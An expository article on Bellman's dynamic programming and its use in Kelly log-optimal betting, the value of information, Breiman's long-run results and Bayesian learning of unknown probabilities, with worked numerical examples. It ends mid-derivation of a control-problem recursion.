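# Bellman's dynamic programming for log-growth and learning under uncertainty

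## What problem does Bellman's recursion solve?

Dynamic programming is a method for making a series of decisions when each one changes the situation in which the next is made. Stock control, machine replacement, missile guidance and repeated betting are all problems of this kind. The method relates the best result obtainable now to the best result obtainable after the first decision, which avoids a search for a complete plan.

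The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He began studying multistage decisions in the summer of 1949 and chose the name a year later, using "programming" to mean planning, according to the memoirs excerpted by Dreyfus in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, names as forerunners Pierre Massé, who worked out during the Second World War how much water French reservoirs should release each month, and a study of spare-part stocks by Kenneth Arrow, Ted Harris and Jacob Marschak. The application to betting came from communication engineering. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how fast a gambler's money can grow when tips arrive over a noisy line, and Bellman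 and Kalaba (1957), in *On the role of dynamic programming in statistical communication theory*, recast the question as a multistage decision process.

At each stage of a multistage decision process, someone makes a choice and then observes an outcome. The state is everything about the present that can affect future rewards. For a gambler who knows the odds, the state is current wealth, regardless of whether it came from one lucky win or ten small ones. A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to every state at every stage. The value function gives the best expected result obtainable from a given state with a given number of stages left.

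*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) addresses the difficulty of finding the best policy by listing every feasible one and comparing their returns. Ten options at each of ten stages make ten billion possible sequences of decisions, even before accounting for chance. But someone carrying out the process doesn't need to know today what to do at stage seven. They only need a rule that gives the current decision for the current state, which reduces the problem to the size of a single decision.

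### The principle of optimality

Bellman started from what he called the principle of optimality. In his 1954 wording, whatever the initial state and initial decisions are, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state those first decisions produce.

A substitution argument supports Bellman's principle of optimality. If a policy's first decision leads to a state from which another continuation would do better, then keeping that decision and switching to the better continuation improves the result, so the original policy was not the best. When Oliver Gross, a colleague at RAND, objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied that it was not even precise, and that a good principle should guide the intuition. The argument assumes that the state contains everything that matters for the future and that a better continuation always makes the whole policy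 better.

To turn the principle into an equation, let p stand for the state, q for the decision and T(p, q) for the state that follows. Suppose first that nothing is left to chance, and that the aim is to make some quantity R of the final state as large as possible. Write f_N(p) for the value of state p with N stages left. With one stage left,

f_1(p) = max over q of R(T(p, q)).

With more stages left, the first decision leads to T(p, q), and the best that anyone can do from there is by definition f_{N−1}(T(p, q)). The first decision should therefore make this as large as possible:

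f_N(p) = max over q of f_{N−1}(T(p, q)), for N = 2, 3, and so on.

This is the Bellman equation, a functional equation because its unknown is a function of the state rather than a number. Backward induction solves it by computing f_1 for every possible state, using f_1 to compute f_2 for every state, and continuing up to f_N. Recording the maximising q at each step gives an optimal policy along with the values. The values are unique, but the policy need not be, because two decisions may tie.

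Many problems pay out along the way and not only at the end. One of Bellman's examples concerns a quantity x that an investor splits into y and x − y. The two parts earn g(y) and h(x − y) and shrink in the process to ay and b(x − y), where a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the investor then splits what is left. The immediate return simply joins the value of the remainder inside the maximum. If the process goes on indefinitely, the number of stages left drops out and

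f(x) = max over y of [g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y))].

Chance requires one more change. A decision now fixes only a probability distribution over the next state, which we can call z. It no longer makes sense to maximise the return itself, so Bellman agrees to judge a policy by its average return. The equation becomes

f_N(p) = max over q of E[f_{N−1}(z)],

where E is the expected value over z, whose distribution depends on p and q. The order of the operations matters here. The term f_{N−1}(z) already contains the best later choices for each particular z, which means that those choices can wait until the outcome is in.

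### A two-game match, solved from the end

A small chess problem shows how the recursion works. Atanasov's *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm* solves it with symbolic probabilities; the numbers here are illustrative. A player has a two-game match against a stronger opponent and can play each game boldly or timidly. Bold play wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. Timid play draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses. If the match is tied after two games, the next decisive game settles it. Timid play can never win a game, so the player would then play boldly and win the match with probability 0.45.

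The state is the player's lead. After two games, the chance of winning the match is 1 for a player who is ahead, 0.45 for one who is level and 0 for one who is behind. The next step is to go back to the second game and use these values to compare the two styles for each lead possible after the first game.

| Lead before game two | Chance if timid | Chance if bold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
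| +1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945 | 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.6975 | timid |
| 0 | 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.405 | 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45 | bold |
| −1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.2025 | bold |

The calculation for the first game needs only the best figure from each row. Bold play leads to +1 or −1 and is worth 0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025, or about 0.537. Timid play leads to 0 or −1 and is worth 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.2025, or about 0.425. So the player should start boldly, then play timidly only when ahead. This gives a better than even chance of winning the match, although the player has at most a 45% chance of winning any single game.

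### Deciding in advance and deciding as one goes

Suppose the player had to choose both styles before the match. Two bold games would win the match with probability 0.425. One bold and one timid game, in either order, would coincidentally give the same probability, and two timid games would give 0.365. The best fixed plan therefore lowers the chance of winning by 11 percentage points compared with the policy. The whole difference comes from matches in which the player loses the first game. A player committed to "bold, then timid" can then no longer win the match, while a player who is free to switch still has a 0.2025 chance. Since the player loses the first game with probability 0.55, the freedom to switch adds 0.55 × 0.2025, or about 0.111, to the overall probability of winning. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) use the same match to illustrate the value of information.

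Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, stress the distinction between choosing all decisions at once and choosing them stage by stage. In a deterministic process the choice between the two is a matter of convenience, because anyone who knows the starting state and the decisions can calculate every later state in advance. In a stochastic process the two procedures are equivalent only in special situations.

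Bellman's gold-mining problem is one such situation. The owner of two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, has one delicate machine. Each use either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left in the chosen mine or wrecks the machine, and the owner wants to maximize the expected amount of gold mined before it breaks. Although chance determines when that happens, the best list of digs chosen in advance does as well as any policy, because the owner can calculate exactly how much gold each mine still holds while the machine works, and has nothing left to decide once it breaks.

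The same problem shows why looking one stage ahead is not enough. Suppose the next dig in Anaconda would bring up 50 units with a 0.8 chance that the machine survives, and the next dig in Bonanza would bring up 100 units with a 0.6 chance. Bonanza has the higher immediate expectation, 60 against 40. But Anaconda followed by Bonanza yields 0.8 × (50 + 0.6 × 100) = 88 on average, while the reverse order yields 0.6 × (100 + 0.8 × 50) = 84. This comparison leads to a rule: divide the expected gold from the next dig by the chance of wrecking the machine, and dig where the ratio is larger. Here the ratio is 40/0.2 = 200 for Anaconda and 60/0.4 = 150 for Bonanza. Bellman describes the rule as immediate expected gain over immediate expected loss, but the formula printed in 1954 divides by one minus the fraction of gold mined, which appears to be a slip. He noted that the rule does not hold in general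 for more complicated processes and cited a counterexample by Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro.

There are far more policies than fixed plans, but backward induction finds the best policy without listing them all. Atanasov counts both for a problem with ten states, ten possible decisions, four stages and a known starting state. There are 10^4 fixed plans. A policy specifies one decision for the starting state and one for each of the ten states at the three later stages. That makes 31 decisions with ten options each, or 10^31 policies. Backward induction settles these decisions one at a time, comparing ten options for each, so it finds the best policy with 310 comparisons.

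### Wealth that multiplies

Repeated betting is a decision process in which the state is the gambler's wealth and the decision is how much to stake. For example, a gambler might play many rounds of an even-money bet, where a win pays an amount equal to the stake, with a 0.6 chance of winning each round. The gambler can reinvest all earlier winnings.

Backward induction shows that a gambler who wants to maximise expected wealth should stake everything on every bet. With one bet left and wealth w, a stake of s produces an expected wealth of 0.6(w + s) + 0.4(w − s) = w + 0.2s. This is largest when s = w, so the gambler stakes everything and the value is 1.2w. With two bets left, every figure in the calculation is multiplied by 1.2, so the gambler again stakes everything and the value is 1.44w. The same reasoning applies however many bets remain.

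After 20 such bets, a gambler who started with $1 has an expected wealth of about $38. That average comes entirely from the roughly 1-in-27,000 chance of winning all 20 bets, which leaves the gambler with more than a million dollars. A single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. The chance of surviving N bets is 0.6^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a gambler who keeps going is ruined with probability one. Kelly made the same point, writing that it is "little comfort" that staking everything maximises expected capital. The recursion correctly finds this policy when the goal is to maximise expected wealth, so the fault lies in the choice of goal.

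Consider instead a gambler who stakes a fixed share x of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + x and a loss multiplies it by 1 − x. After W wins and L losses,

final wealth = initial wealth × (1 + x)^W × (1 − x)^L,

whatever the order in which the wins and losses came. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(final wealth / initial wealth) = W log(1 + x) + L log(1 − x).

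The left-hand side is the log-growth, in nats if the logarithm is natural. Each bet now adds its own term, so by the law of large numbers, the average log-growth per bet over a long run of independent bets approaches its expected value, 0.6 log(1 + x) + 0.4 log(1 − x). Staking everything means x = 1, which makes the second term minus infinity, and no number of wins can make up for a single loss.

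The Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after one bet, is x = 0.2 for this bet. Staking it gives an expected log-growth of about 0.020 nats per bet. Twelve wins and eight losses, the most likely result of 20 bets, turn $1 into about $1.50. Expected wealth after 20 bets is $2.19, compared with $38 for the gambler who stakes everything, but the chance of finishing ahead is about 60% instead of one in 27,000.

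Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to the sum, not because people value money logarithmically. This argument therefore depends on reinvestment. In Kelly's example, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His wealth then grows by addition, so he should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return. Kelly also conceded that if play stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke.

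### Learning a probability from counts

So far the gambler has known that the chance of winning is 0.6. Often this chance, θ, is unknown, and the only evidence about it is the record of wins and losses. The gambler can start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and use Bayes' rule to revise it based on the record. The revised distribution, the posterior, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the record under each θ. For W wins and L losses, that probability is proportional to θ^W (1 − θ)^L.

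The arithmetic becomes very easy if the prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), for positive a and b. Multiplying it by θ^W (1 − θ)^L only raises the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + W, b + L). One can read a and b as prior counts of wins and losses, to which the observed counts are added. The mean of the posterior,

(a + W) / (a + b + W + L),

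is also the probability that the next bet wins, given everything seen so far.

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Conjugate priors*, consider a bent coin that lands heads 8 times in 12 tosses. Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), every probability of heads θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The tosses update this prior to Beta(9, 5), whose mean of 9/14, or 0.64, is slightly closer to one half than the raw frequency of 0.67. Someone who started with Beta(50, 50), a firm belief that the coin is nearly fair, would end with Beta(58, 54) and a mean of 0.52. Both priors have a mean of one half, but Beta(50, 50) takes more evidence to move.

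The posterior doesn't depend on the order of the results or the reason for stopping. In an example from Orloff and Bloom, two people start from a Beta(5, 5) prior. One decides to toss a coin five times, and the other decides to toss until the first tail. Both get four heads and one tail, so both arrive at Beta(9, 6). A gambler who stops or changes the stake because of earlier results therefore doesn't need to correct the update.

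In 1959, Bellman and Kalaba made problems with unknown probabilities computable by summarizing the gambler's past results as two numbers, the wins and losses so far. Once the prior is fixed, these counts completely determine the probability distribution over θ, the unknown chance of winning. The state can therefore include the counts, now called an information state, alongside the gambler's wealth. Otherwise it would have to include the entire distribution, and the value would be a function of a function.

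## How does the recursion split expected log-growth into single bets?

When the gambler knows the chance of winning, the Bellman equation for log-growth has an exact solution. Suppose every bet pays even money and wins with the same known probability p, independently of the others. Write x for current wealth, f for the share of it that the gambler stakes, and F_N(x) for the highest expected logarithm of final wealth with N bets left. With no bets left there is nothing to decide, so F_0(x) = ln x. Before that, a stake of fx turns x into x + fx after a win and x − fx after a loss, so

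F_N(x) = max over f of [p F_{N−1}(x + fx) + (1 − p) F_{N−1}(x − fx)], with f between 0 and 1.

### Solving the equation

With one bet left, the quantity to maximise is p ln(x(1 + f)) + (1 − p) ln(x(1 − f)). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each term contains ln x. Since p and 1 − p add up to one, a single ln x comes out in front:

F_1(x) = ln x + max over f of [p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)].

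The bracket contains only p and f, so the best share to stake doesn't depend on wealth, and a millionaire should stake the same share as someone with ten dollars.

The derivative of the bracket with respect to f is

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (2p − 1 − f)/(1 − f²).

If p is above one half, the derivative is positive for shares below 2p − 1 and negative for shares above it, so the best share is f* = 2p − 1. If p is one half or less, the derivative is negative for every positive f and the gambler should not bet. At the best share, 1 + f* = 2p and 1 − f* = 2(1 − p), which makes the maximum of the bracket

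L(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For p at or below one half, L(p) is zero.

The rest is induction. Suppose that F_{N−1}(x) = ln x + (N − 1)L(p) for every level of wealth. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

F_N(x) = ln x + (N − 1)L(p) + max over f of [p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)] = ln x + N L(p).

The bracket is unchanged, so f* is too. The formula holds with no bets left, so by induction it holds for any number of bets.

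The term (N − 1)L(p), the expected log-growth from all later bets, is the same after a win as after a loss, so it does not affect how much to stake now. A myopic rule, which maximises the result of the current stage and ignores later stages, is therefore optimal here, although it failed in the gold-mining problem.

### One hundred bets at 60%

For p = 0.6 these formulas give the familiar share of 0.2 and growth of 0.0201 nats per bet, which comes to about 2.01 nats over 100 bets. The most likely record, 60 wins and 40 losses, multiplies wealth by e^2.01, or about 7.5. Other shares do worse:

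| Share staked each time | Expected log-growth per bet (nats) | What $1 becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0150 | $4.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | $7.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.0147 | $4.37 |
| 0.4 | −0.0024 | $0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.0340 | $0.03 |

Growth falls to zero at a share of about 0.39. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing this critical share. In the long run, a gambler's fortune grows without limit if the share staked is always below it and shrinks towards zero if the share is always above it, even though every bet is favourable.

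Log-growth over 100 bets can differ widely from its expected value. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, measure the spread by the variance of log-growth, which for an even-money bet is p(1 − p)[ln(1 + f) − ln(1 − f)]² per bet. With p = 0.6 and a share of 0.2, the standard deviation over 100 bets is 1.99 nats, almost as large as the mean, and the gambler has an 18% chance of finishing with less than the starting amount. Halving the share to 0.1 keeps three quarters of the expected growth, halves the standard deviation and cuts the chance of a loss to about 6%. People who bet less than the Kelly fraction usually do so to get less variable results in return for lower expected log-growth, which means that they have some goal besides expected log-growth.

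### What Kelly proved and what the recursion added

Kelly compared gamblers who each stake a constant share of their capital. He found that the one who stakes 2p − 1 will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of any other and stay ahead. But a gambler could also vary the share, for example by staking more after a loss or less towards the end, and Kelly admitted that theorems "remain to be proved" about such strategies.

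Bellman and Kalaba wrote in 1957 that they would complete Kelly's analysis "in some essential points". Their recursion lets the gambler bet a different share of wealth at each stage and each level of wealth, but the optimal share turns out to be constant. This policy is optimal for any number of bets, so the argument does not need a long run. However, the recursion ranks policies by the expected logarithm of final wealth, whereas Kelly had asked whose fortune ends up larger, a question Breiman answered in 1961.

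The teaching notes *Optimal gambling* set out the same induction but credit the dynamic-programming treatment to the American probabilist Sheldon Ross, whose paper appeared 17 years after Bellman and Kalaba's. That paper, *Dynamic programming and gambling models* (Ross, 1974), solves different problems, in which a gambler stakes whole dollars and wants either to reach a set fortune or to keep playing for as long as possible. If p is at least one half, always betting one dollar is best for both purposes. A report version of the paper, Ross (1972), mentions the Kelly strategy only when describing Breiman's work. The mix-up may come from a later textbook by Ross, from which Operations Research Models and Methods' *Log Gambler* takes its example of a gambler who maximises the logarithm of wealth.

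### A shorter proof, and where it stops working

The result also has a proof without dynamic programming. Let f_k be the share staked on bet k, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, and let R_k be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Final wealth is the product

X_N = x(1 + f_1 R_1)(1 + f_2 R_2) … (1 + f_N R_N),

and its logarithm is ln x plus the sum of the terms ln(1 + f_k R_k). Whatever the history before bet k, the expected value of the kth term is at most L(p), and it equals L(p) only if f_k = 2p − 1. Averaging over all histories and adding up the terms shows that no policy has an expected logarithm above ln x + N L(p). The constant share reaches this bound.

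This argument is quicker, but it works only if the gambler can stake the same best share whatever happened earlier. Many practical restrictions prevent this. Suppose p is still 0.6, but stakes must be whole dollars and the gambler has $2. The Kelly stake would be 40 cents, which the rule forbids. With one bet left, the gambler should sit out, because staking $1 gives an expected logarithm of 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 1 = 0.659, while sitting out gives ln 2 = 0.693.

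With seven or more bets left, backward induction gives a different answer: the gambler should stake the dollar. A win leads to $3, where a one-dollar stake is no longer too large a share and the fortune can start to grow. A loss leaves $1, which the gambler can never again risk because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With exactly seven bets left, staking is worth 0.6944 and sitting out 0.6931, a tiny advantage that increases with the number of bets left. The myopic rule is no longer optimal because the value of the later bets now depends on wealth in a way that ln x does not capture. The same recursion still works, but it needs a table of values for each whole-dollar fortune.

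### Why the gambler need not save up for better bets

Now suppose bet k wins with probability p_k, which may differ from bet to bet. According to Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, Bellman and Kalaba had extended Kelly's model to independent bets of this kind. The recursion adds the constant L(p_k) for each bet k, so the value becomes ln x + L(p_1) + … + L(p_N).

Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, points out that a gambler should take a marginal bet today even if a very good one is coming tomorrow, and doesn't need to know the later probabilities. Suppose today's bet wins with probability 0.55 and tomorrow's with probability 0.9. The best shares of wealth to bet are 0.1 and 0.8, which add 0.005 and 0.368 nats to expected log-wealth. Skipping today's bet loses the 0.005 without increasing the 0.368. A loss today leaves less money for tomorrow,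 but it lowers final wealth by the same 10%, and therefore log-wealth by the same amount, whether tomorrow's bet is good or bad.

The results don't have to be independent either. In one of Ferguson's examples, a dealer turns over the cards of a shuffled deck one at a time. The deck starts with equal numbers of red and black cards, and the gambler may bet at even money on the colour of each card before it is turned over. The chance of each colour depends on the cards already dealt, but the best policy is still to bet the Kelly fraction for the current chances.

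A gambler with $1 bets on the colour of each card drawn from a deck of two red and two black cards. The gambler bets nothing on the first card. If it is red, two of the remaining three cards are black, so the gambler stakes a third of the money on black. If that bet wins, the gambler has $1.33 and one card of each colour remains. The gambler skips the next card and doubles the money on the last one, whose colour is then certain. If the bet loses, the gambler has $0.67, but both remaining cards must be black, so the gambler doubles the money twice. Either way the final amount is $2.67. Playing a full deck of 52 cards in the same way turns $1 into about $9.08, whatever the order of the cards.

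Ferguson and Gilstein prove that the myopic rule maximises expected log-growth for any joint distribution of returns, however the investments depend on one another or on the past. This includes the case where the gambler does not know the chance of winning and revises an estimate of it from the results. They assume that the investor knows the joint distribution and that the size of the investments does not affect later returns or what the investor observes. As before, future growth may depend on the history, but if it does not depend on today's stake, it cannot change which stake is best.

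### Races with several outcomes

An even-money bet has two outcomes. Kelly also treated a race with many, in which horse i wins with probability p_i and a winning dollar returns o_i dollars, including the stake. Suppose that the gambler divides all the money among the horses, putting a share b_i on horse i. If that horse wins, wealth is multiplied by b_i o_i, so the expected log-growth from one race is

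sum over i of p_i ln(b_i o_i) = sum of p_i ln b_i + sum of p_i ln o_i.

The gambler controls only the first sum, which is largest when b_i = p_i. Because ln t is never more than t − 1, the sum of p_i ln(b_i/p_i) is at most the sum of p_i(b_i/p_i − 1). This bound is the sum of the b_i minus the sum of the p_i, which is zero because both sums are 1, and setting b_i = p_i reaches it. So the gambler should bet in proportion to the probabilities and, as Kelly remarked, ignore the posted odds.

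A gambler who divides all the money among the horses can still keep part of it safe by placing bets that cancel out. This works if the track keeps nothing for itself, which means that the reciprocals of the odds add up to one. The even-money bet with p = 0.6 is a race of this kind. Putting 60% on a win and 40% on a loss has the same effect as staking 20% on a win and keeping the rest.

For example, three horses might have winning chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the track paying $3 per dollar staked on the winner. Betting all wealth in proportion to these chances multiplies it by 1.5, 0.9 or 0.6, and the expected log-growth is 0.069 nats. The gambler could get the same results by keeping 60% in cash and staking 30% on the favourite and 10% on the second horse. The stake on the second horse is worthwhile even though it returns only 90 cents per dollar on average, because it pays only when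 the favourite loses, and an extra dollar is worth more to a gambler who maximises the logarithm of wealth when he has less money.

If the track takes a cut, the gambler can no longer use bets that cancel out in place of cash, and has to consider the odds. Kelly's procedure for this case ranks the horses by p_i o_i, the average return on a dollar, then works down the list to find how many to back and how much cash to hold. Suppose the track returns only $2.70 on each of the three horses. The gambler then keeps 77.1% in cash and bets 21.4% on the favourite and 1.4% on the second horse, even though a dollar on the second horse now returns only 81 cents on average. Growth falls by about half, to 0.035 nats.

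The recursion still holds because each race multiplies wealth by a factor that depends on the shares and not on wealth itself. As before, ln x separates out as its own term, and the best expected log-growth from one race replaces L(p).

### What a tip is worth

Kelly's gambler has a private wire that carries the result of each race before the bookmaker closes the betting. The wire is noisy, so the message Y may differ from the true result X. After receiving message j, the gambler uses Bayes' rule to find the probability p(i|j) that each horse i has won, and bets that share of wealth on it.

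Suppose the odds are fair, so that o_i = 1/p_i. Without the wire, the best growth is zero. With it, the expected log-growth is

sum over i and j of p(i, j) ln[p(i|j)/p_i] = H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y),

where p(i, j) is the joint probability of the result and the message. H(X), the entropy of the result, is minus the sum of p_i ln p_i and measures how uncertain the gambler is beforehand. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after the message. The difference between them is the mutual information, which Claude Shannon had introduced in 1948 to measure how much a channel transmits.

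The bet with a 60% chance of winning fits this description if two teams are evenly matched, the bookmaker offers even money, and the wire is right 60% of the time. The mutual information is ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, which is L(0.6). At 0.0201 nats per game, a fortune typically takes about 34 games to double. A wire that is right 90% of the time carries 0.368 nats per game, so the fortune typically doubles in less than two games. A perfect wire carries ln 2 nats, or one bit, and the fortune doubles every game.

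If the track takes no cut, the gambler can profit from a bookmaker's wrong odds even without the wire, and the wire still adds exactly I(X;Y) to expected log-growth. This equality no longer holds when the track takes a cut. For example, if a winning dollar returns $1.90 instead of $2, a tip that is right 52% of the time returns only 98.8 cents on average per dollar staked. The gambler should not bet, so the tip is worthless even though it contains information.

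Later work extended the formula to more complicated tips. When races depend on earlier races and messages arrive one at a time, some of the information comes too late to bet on. *On directed information and gambling* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman) shows that the gain in growth is then the directed information, which measures how much the messages received so far reveal about the current race, given the earlier results. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) finds the largest possible increase in growth for each limit on the number of bits an investor can receive describing the information.

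### The value of a channel to its user

Shannon had given the transmission rate a meaning through coding, by showing that a sender with a suitable code can transmit at that rate with as few errors as desired. But engineers were also using the rate to judge systems such as radar, where nobody encodes anything, and Kelly thought they had no justification for this. One remedy was to assign a cost to every possible error, but he rejected it as too general because the costs would depend on things outside the communication system. The gambler gave him a case where, without any code, the rate measures something useful, the growth of money.

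Bellman and Kalaba judged a channel's usefulness by considering the person at the receiving end, who makes a series of decisions based on the messages. The channel's value is how much better that person can do with it than without it, and dynamic programming can calculate this for many different users. For a gambler who reinvests everything at fair odds and maximises log-growth, the value over N bets is N I(X;Y), so Shannon's measure is the solution to one of many such decision problems.

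The relative value of two channels depends on who uses them. To the gambler who reinvests, the 90% wire is worth about 18 times as much as the 60% wire. To Kelly's married gambler, who is allowed to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest, it is worth only four times as much, an average of 80 cents a week compared with 20 cents. Marcus (1958), in *The utility of a communication channel and applications to suboptimal information handling*, developed this point at RAND. He used what he called the Kelly-Bellman-Kalaba model to study receivers whose betting is restricted, and concluded that a system's information rate depends on how its user handles the information.

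A limit on stakes can greatly reduce the value of information. If the gambler may never stake more than 10% of current wealth, the 60% wire yields 0.0150 nats per bet, three quarters of its unrestricted value, while the 90% wire yields 0.075 nats, only a fifth. Someone under such a limit would gain much less from buying a better wire than the increase in mutual information, I(X;Y). It therefore seems more accurate to call I(X;Y) the value of information to a particular kind of user than its value in general.

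### Breiman's long-run results

Breiman took up the question that Kelly had left open: does the log-optimal gambler really end up richer than gamblers who vary their stakes? The even-money bet shows why the answer is yes. Compare the Kelly gambler with a rival who bets on the same events and stakes a share g. A win multiplies the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's by (1 + g)/(2p), and a loss multiplies it by (1 − g)/(2(1 − p)). The expected multiplier is

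p(1 + g)/(2p) + (1 − p)(1 − g)/(2(1 − p)) = (1 + g)/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1.

The rival's choice of g cancels out. If the two gamblers start with equal fortunes, the expected ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's stays at one however the rival varies the stakes. The rival therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever becoming ten times as rich as the Kelly gambler.

For repeated games in general, Breiman proved that this ratio converges to a finite limit with probability one, and that the expected value of the limit is at most one. He also showed that the outcome depends on the rival's shortfall at each bet, which is the best possible expected log-growth minus the rival's. If the rival never risks everything and the shortfalls add up to infinity, the Kelly gambler becomes infinitely richer than the rival. If their total is finite, the rival keeps a positive fraction of the Kelly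 gambler's wealth. Someone who always stakes 10% on the 60% bet has a shortfall of 0.005 nats each time and ends up infinitely far behind, but someone who switches to 20% after 100 bets does not. These theorems compare fortunes and don't establish that a person ought to want the policy that wins the comparison, as the economist Paul Samuelson insisted.

Someone who stakes slightly more than the Kelly gambler on a single bet will be richer afterwards with probability 0.6. Ferguson describes a result by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover that limits this advantage. Two players start with a dollar each, and each may first exchange it for any random amount that averages one dollar. They then bet on the same favourable event, and the richer player wins. A player who exchanges the dollar for an amount spread evenly between zero and two dollars, then stakes the Kelly fraction, loses with probability at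 most one half, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee fails if the players can bet on separate events.

Breiman's other criterion was the average time needed to reach a distant target. Each Kelly bet adds L(p) to the logarithm of the gambler's fortune on average, so when p is 60%, the Kelly gambler needs about 343 bets to multiply a fortune by a thousand, compared with about 459 for someone who stakes 10%. Breiman showed that, as the target grows, any other policy takes longer on average by the sum of its shortfalls divided by the best growth rate, apart from a technical exception for certain values of p. A gambler who stakes 10% for the first 100 bets and 20% after that reaches a distant target about 25 bets later on average than the Kelly gambler. Another policy may reach nearer targets faster, but its average lead over the Kelly policy never exceeds a fixed number of bets, which is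 the same for all targets and policies.

A gambler who wants only to reach a target by a fixed deadline may need a very different policy. With one bet left and half the target in hand, he should stake everything, which succeeds with probability 0.6, while the Kelly stake of 20% can't reach the target even if the bet wins. Breiman solved this problem with a recursion like Bellman's and found a best policy that doesn't depend on p as long as p is above one half. He then proved that the largest gap between this policy's chance of success and the Kelly policy's, over all starting fortunes, tends to zero as the number of bets grows.

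He could not find the policy that minimises the expected time to reach a given target. He conjectured that the best policy stakes the Kelly fraction up to some level of wealth, and above that level stakes just enough to reach the target with one win. A later counterexample refuted the conjecture.

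## How does learning enter the recursion?

When the chance of winning is unknown, the gambler's state must include the record of wins and losses as well as wealth. Bellman and Kalaba worked out this idea for decision processes in general and illustrated it with a small control problem. They made the decision-maker's knowledge part of the state and kept the recursion the same.

### Three levels of uncertainty

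In the control problem, an operator tries to keep a quantity u, such as the reading on a gauge, close to zero. At each stage the operator picks a correction v between −V and V. The next reading is au + v plus a disturbance, where a is a known constant. The operator aims to minimise b times the sum of the squared readings, where b is a known weight, plus the absolute value of the last reading.

Bellman and Kalaba treat three versions of the process. Level zero has no disturbance, so the process is deterministic. At the first level, the disturbance is 1 with a known probability θ and 0 otherwise, independently at each stage. At the second level, θ is still fixed, but the operator does not know it.

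Bellman's later RAND memorandum, *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, describes how the levels of uncertainty could continue. Someone who doesn't know a parameter gives it a probability distribution. If they don't know the distribution either, they treat it as a random member of a family, but they may not know the family, and so on. For a single unknown probability, these extra levels don't change any decision, because someone who gives different weights to several priors can average them into one prior.

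### A state that contains a distribution

At the second level, Bellman and Kalaba assume that the decision-maker starts with an estimate of the unknown distribution and has a rule for revising it after each observation. Until new evidence arrives, the decision-maker treats the current estimate as the true distribution. They also assume that the decision-maker observes the physical state correctly and is unsure only about θ.

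The state then consists of the physical state p, here the gauge reading, and what Bellman and Kalaba call the information pattern, G, which is the current estimate of how outcomes depend on decisions. After a decision q leads to a new physical state w, the decision-maker revises G to a new estimate H. Bellman and Kalaba label the change in p "observed" and the change in G "hypothesized". Anyone can read the new physical state off the gauge, but the new estimate depends on the rule the decision-maker has adopted.

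For a problem of maximisation, the Bellman equation becomes

f_N(p, G) = max over q of E[f_{N−1}(w, H)],

where w has the distribution that G gives for state p and decision q. G therefore enters twice, as the source of the probabilities and as part of the state.

The equation is useful for proving that optimal policies exist, but it is almost useless for computing them. Backward induction requires the value of every possible state, and the states now include every distribution the decision-maker might come to hold. Even if θ could take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the operator expressed the probability of each value in whole percentages, there would be about 47 trillion distributions to consider for each gauge reading.

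### From a distribution to two counts

The remedy is to find a family of distributions in which updating any member gives a member of the same family. If a short list of numbers α identifies each member, an observation changes α into another list β. The value then depends on p and α, which are ordinary numbers, and the recursion needs only a formula for computing β from α, the decision and the observation.

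In the control problem, as in repeated betting, two counts are enough: m, the number of stages at which the disturbance has come, and n, the number at which it has not. This works for any prior, not only a beta distribution. The probability of another disturbance is

p_{m,n} = ∫ θ^{m+1} (1 − θ)^n dG(θ) / ∫ θ^m (1 − θ)^n dG(θ),

where G now stands for the prior over θ and the integrals run from 0 to 1. Under the flat prior it equals (m + 1)/(m + n + 2).

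Let f_N(c, m, n) be the lowest expected cost with N stages left, when the gauge reads c and the counts are m and n. With one stage left,

f_1(c, m, n) = min over v of { p_{m,n} [b(ac + v + 1)² + |ac + v + 1|] + (1 − p_{m,n}) [b(ac + v)² + |ac + v|] },

with v between −V and V. For two or more stages,

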